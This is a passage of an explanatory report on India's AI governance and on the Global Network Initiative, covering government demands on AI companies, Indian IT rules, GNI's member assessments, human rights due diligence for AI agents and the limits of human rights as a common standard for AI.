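| Rules on indirect discrimination by software | Has no general law on algorithmic decisions | Not met |
| A review of existing rules before writing new ones | Recommended this in its 2025 AI guidelines | Partly met |
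| Consumer protection against misuse of data | Banned some disclosures of personal information in a 2019 law | Partly met |
| More attention to data in competition law | Was still working on a Digital Competition Bill in 2025 | Partly met |
| No widespread patenting of algorithms | Has kept the exclusion in Section 3(k) | Met |

These results do not show how much influence CIS had. The Srikrishna Committee cited CIS's work several times, but many other groups were also asking for a privacy law, and Parliament passed a different bill five years later. The Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, even though Sinha and colleagues had asked for a law that dealt with the use of public data to train AI.

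### The argument for light regulation

In April 2023 the IT ministry told Parliament that it had no plans to regulate AI because it wanted the sector to grow. It took a similar position in its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, which include the principle of "innovation over restraint". The ministry did not think India needed a separate AI law yet, since existing laws could deal with many of the risks. The guidelines rely mainly on those laws and voluntary measures, with amendments to fill gaps.

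There is a good case for this in some sectors. If a town has no cancer specialist, delaying a useful diagnostic tool can also harm patients. NITI Aayog similarly argued that human decisions are already biased and that software might be fairer, though it still wanted higher standards for AI than for people.

Vipra replies that existing laws leave most algorithmic decisions unregulated. Delivery drivers and other gig workers in India have protested against apps that block their accounts or rate them without a clear explanation. Police use facial recognition without a clear legal basis. Vipra also thinks the government often makes AI policy in reaction to political problems. In March 2024, for example, it told large technology firms to get permission before releasing some AI models, then dropped the requirement 15 days later.

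Abraham and colleagues had suggested co-regulation as a middle course in 2018, drawing on an earlier proposal. They doubted that self-regulation would work in India, which lacked strong industry bodies. Companies would use their technical knowledge to write their own standards, but a privacy commissioner would have to approve them and could enforce them.

In February 2026 India required online platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video, but at the international AI summit in New Delhi that month it continued to favour voluntary measures. Thirteen AI companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test them in more languages (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026, *For People, Planet, and Progress*), but neither promise would help the woman find out why the lender turned her down.

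## What have Hickok and the Global Network Initiative said about AI and government demands on companies?

Hickok's papers at CIS were mostly about what the Indian government did with AI, while the Global Network Initiative (GNI) focuses more on what governments demand from the companies that build and run it. Hickok has said fairly little about AI under her own name since joining GNI's staff. Her fullest statement is an interview that GNI posted in December 2025. The interview first appeared in GNI's annual report for 2024, so it mostly describes that year.

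Hickok said that GNI kept seeing "shifts toward securitization and sovereignty", particularly in AI, meaning that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and want more control over their own chips, data and models. She thought that people debating AI had paid too little attention to how government interventions affect human rights, and she was excited that GNI had begun to document these effects. She also pointed to gaps in evidence and expertise from the "Global Majority", roughly the countries outside North America and Europe. Some governments were deliberately departing from the rules that Europe and North America had set.

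She gave no figures in the interview for the shift towards security and did not mention India, but American limits on chip exports and India's plan to develop its own AI chip both fit her description.

Hickok's colleagues have done much of GNI's public speaking on AI. For example, Min Thu Aung represented GNI at its session on AI risk at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. Global Network Initiative (2025) announced that Hickok would take part in a workshop in Namibia that year, but the workshop was about a UN review of internet governance.

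### What member companies promise

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) dates from 2008 and had 85 members when it issued a statement against bans on communications platforms. Its company members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and the African phone company MTN. CIS took part in GNI's AI working group.

GNI's member companies promise to protect their users' privacy and freedom of expression when a government's demands conflict with international standards. GNI still expects them to obey local laws, while limiting the harm as much as they can, and to consider the safety and liberty of their staff, whom a government could arrest.

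The same promises apply to orders to remove content, hand over data or shut down a network. A shutdown is the least targeted of these because it affects everyone in an area. The Global Network Initiative and Telecommunications Industry Dialogue warned in their *Joint Statement on Network and Service Shutdowns* that shutdowns can cut people off from emergency services, payments and healthcare.

### A demand to identify a ChatGPT user

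*Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes an American child-safety case in which a suspect told an undercover FBI officer about prompts he had typed into ChatGPT. The government then used the prompts to try to identify him. This is a "reverse search", in which investigators start with something a person typed and ask who typed it, rather than asking for a known person's data.

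A company following GNI's guidelines would handle such a demand roughly like this:

1. It asks for a written order that gives the legal basis and follows the country's own procedures. It should already have a policy for officials who won't put a demand in writing.
2. It checks whether a clear law allows the demand, whether the aim is legitimate, and whether the demand is necessary and proportionate. Protecting children is plainly a legitimate aim.
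3. It reads the order narrowly. Here that might mean identifying the one account that entered those exact prompts, without handing over years of conversations.
4. If the order fails the test, the company asks officials to narrow it, challenges it or otherwise limits what it hands over.
5. It tells the user if the law allows, and keeps a record of the demand.

Abdalla thought the request was appropriately narrow and noted that it helped solve the crime. If the police instead asked for everyone who had used a chatbot to find out where a protest would take place, they could use the same technique to identify thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. That demand would probably fail at the second step.

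The data a company stores also matters, because the company cannot hand over conversations that it has deleted or cannot link to a user. Keeping less data has a drawback, though, since companies use old conversations to personalise their products and make them safer. The risks are greater with AI agents, which may have access to a user's email, browsing history and passwords.

### Could a company follow these steps in India?

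Recent Indian rules make nearly every step harder. The February 2026 rules on labelling AI-generated media also cut the time companies have to obey a government takedown order from 36 hours to three, according to an Internet Freedom Foundation statement published by NewsClick (2026). Even a large company would struggle to investigate whether a post was illegal or to challenge the order in that time.

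In March 2026 the government proposed further changes. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) warned of more censorship, weaker privacy and less due process. CADE's *GNI warns India's draft IT Rules could expand executive control* (2026) reports that the draft would require platforms to keep user data for at least 180 days. That would stop a company from protecting its users by deleting their data sooner. GNI also objected that a platform's "safe harbour", its legal protection from liability for what users post, could depend on obeying government directions. A company that refused an order would then risk losing that protection as well as the case.

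Telling users about takedowns is also difficult. According to CADE's *IFF raises concerns over social media takedowns* (2026), people whose posts disappear get a generic notice that the content is "withheld in India", often with no detailed explanation. The government has also proposed letting several more ministries issue final blocking orders.

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has worked on these problems in India since 2012. In its *GNI Submission on Draft Amendments to Intermediary Guidelines in India*, GNI asked the government to let companies review orders and challenge them in court where appropriate. The 2026 rules make that harder, so GNI's advice does not seem to have had much effect.

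For the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, GNI and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi focused on who took part. They paid for four dozen academics and campaigners from the Global Majority to travel there, according to GNI's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* (2026). This was a practical response to the gap in expertise that Hickok had described, but the gap remained in July, when participants at a follow-up meeting in Geneva complained that the people AI affects most were still largely absent from UN discussions. Hickok appears to have said little in public about India's AI policy since she joined GNI.

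### Can GNI hold its own members to account?

Independent assessors examine the policies of GNI's member companies and how those companies handled real government demands. Other members then review the results. Hickok said in the interview that GNI had opened this review, previously limited to board members, to its accountability committee.

Anjum (2026) wrote in *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* that six companies completed an assessment in 2025. It was Google's fifth and Meta's fourth, but the first for MTN, Zoom and the Wikimedia Foundation. GNI advised Zoom to set up a human rights team under a senior manager. MTN needed simpler guidance for non-expert local staff, and Wikimedia needed written procedures to treat demands from different countries consistently.

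Advice like this can help, but a company with good procedures can still hand over data it should have withheld. Outsiders often cannot tell, because many demands are secret. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, left GNI in 2013 because, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, it no longer trusted what member companies were free to tell it about government surveillance.

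GNI's funding is another concern, because companies provide some of it and can leave if they dislike GNI's conclusions. In 2024 GNI also began to earn revenue by arranging contact between companies and human rights groups, and it helped one company deal with conditions in Myanmar. Hickok said she was proud of this work, which she thought built trust and diversified GNI's funding. But it may also make GNI more reluctant to criticise a client, a risk she did not discuss in the interview.

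The best defence of GNI is that companies admit more in a private discussion than they would to a regulator. Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance, which is a GNI member, made a similar point about due diligence in general. She suggested that companies may look harder for problems if finding one does not automatically lead to a penalty, according to Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025). The argument is plausible, but it supports GNI as a place to learn much more than as a help to users whose data a company has already handed over.

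GNI does not treat voluntary promises as a substitute for law. Anjum argued that such promises prepare companies for legal requirements, and gave the example of Google, which built the EU's rules for online platforms into risk assessments that GNI's principles had already influenced. GNI's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026) records that some participants at the Geneva meeting wanted to go further and replace large technology companies' voluntary commitments with legal obligations.

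### How governments influence AI

The project Hickok mentioned in the interview led to the Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, published in October 2025. GNI's working group divided AI into three stages: infrastructure, such as chips and data centres; development, which includes collecting data and training models; and deployment, when people use the models. It also described five ways that governments intervene.

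| Type of intervention | Example | Main right affected |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | China requires training data to reflect "core socialist values" | Freedom of expression |
| Voluntary guidance | Singapore encourages financial firms to audit their AI for fairness | Non-discrimination |
| Investment | India funds translation tools for its local languages | Non-discrimination |
| Buying and using AI | Israel uses facial recognition for surveillance | Privacy |
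| Informal pressure | Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate AI companies for political bias | Freedom of expression |

The examples show that governments can help as well as harm. Matching each example to a single right is a simplification, since surveillance also affects free speech. Governments can also do harm by failing to act, if that leaves companies free to collect personal data without safeguards.

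GNI wanted governments and companies to judge these interventions by the test in the second step above, which comes from international law and resembles the one Indian courts use for privacy. The test is easiest to apply when a government directly limits what a chatbot can say, and harder to apply to chip exports, where the effects on people are indirect. An export ban might serve national security but also deprive researchers in an unrelated country of computing power.

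The brief uses prominent examples that GNI chose from public sources, so it does not show how common each kind of intervention is or how many people it affects. Informal pressure is probably the hardest to count because officials can apply it in a phone call.

Google and Meta belonged to the working group, and some of its advice suits them. GNI warned governments to be careful about making companies liable for AI-generated content, because companies that fear liability might remove too much. That concern is reasonable, but less liability would also save companies money. GNI also suggested that governments could require companies to assess their effects on human rights, though, which would give Google and Meta more work.

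### Due diligence starts with the person harmed

Human rights due diligence is the process by which a company identifies, prevents and accounts for its effects on human rights. It overlaps with a technical risk assessment, but it starts with who could be hurt, while an engineer may mainly check whether a system works.

Suppose a company sells the police a face-matching system that wrongly flags one passer-by in a thousand. The system might score 99.9% on a technical test, but if 50,000 people walk past the camera each day, the police will still get about 50 false matches daily.

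Due diligence would involve finding out who those 50 people are, whether they come disproportionately from one group, and what the police do to them. It would also require a remedy, such as a quick way to correct the error and compensation for anyone wrongly detained. The police are the company's customer, but most of the people at risk never chose to use the product. If the company cannot reduce the harm enough, it may need to refuse the sale.

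AI agents make this harder. At a GNI discussion, Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law said that agents can share data between services and pass tasks to other agents (Yang, 2026, *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments*). A person who agreed to the first step may not know about later ones, and may be unable to tell which system caused the harm. Wisniak was especially worried about policing and immigration enforcement, where an agent could select a target, match the person's face and manage the resulting case.

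Agents can also change after testing, as they gain new tools and store more information. Yang cited research in which language models inferred facts such as location and income from anonymised Reddit profiles with up to 85% accuracy. A single assessment before launch would miss risks that develop later, so Wisniak's organisation wants companies to repeat the assessment for as long as a system is in use.

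Technical testing is still necessary because nobody could estimate the number of false matches without it. GNI tried to bring the two approaches together at its Annual Learning Forum in November 2026. Anjum (2026) wrote in *Event Resources* that people working on AI safety and on human rights were "too often siloed". The programme included a talk by Nancy Adossi of Masakhane Hub on whose languages and voices count in safety work.

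### Do human rights work as a common standard?

The main argument for using human rights is that governments have already agreed to be bound by them. India ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1979, so a company can object to an Indian order without appealing to American or European values. Caitlin Kraft-Buchman of Women at the Table, a group that works on gender and technology, said at GNI's June 2025 session that ethical principles are "very a la carte", because each company can choose its own.

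But no police force enforces the treaty, and China has signed but not ratified it. The UN principles on business and human rights do not legally bind companies. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025) reports that 21 countries had endorsed the Freedom Online Coalition's statement on AI and human rights when the coalition, a group of governments, launched it in June 2025. That is a small minority of the world's countries, and a government that wants to control AI for political reasons has little incentive to join them.

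Accepting the standards does not always prevent harm either. At the launch, the Dutch ambassador Ernst Noorman admitted that biased software for detecting welfare fraud had caused one of his country's most painful human rights failures. The Netherlands has since adopted human rights impact assessments and set up a public register, which listed more than a thousand government algorithms by 2025. The standards still gave people a way to describe what had gone wrong and demand changes.

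Some harms may not fit the framework well. Richard Ringfield of BSR, which advises companies on social responsibility, pointed out at GNI's session that many of AI's largest effects will be on whole societies, through changes to education and work. Kakkar replied that lawyers were already extending rights such as privacy to groups. That could help a neighbourhood that the police watch too closely. It is less clear how it would help translators whose pay falls because thousands of customers switch to AI, since no single company or official made that decision, so it is hard to say who owes them a remedy.
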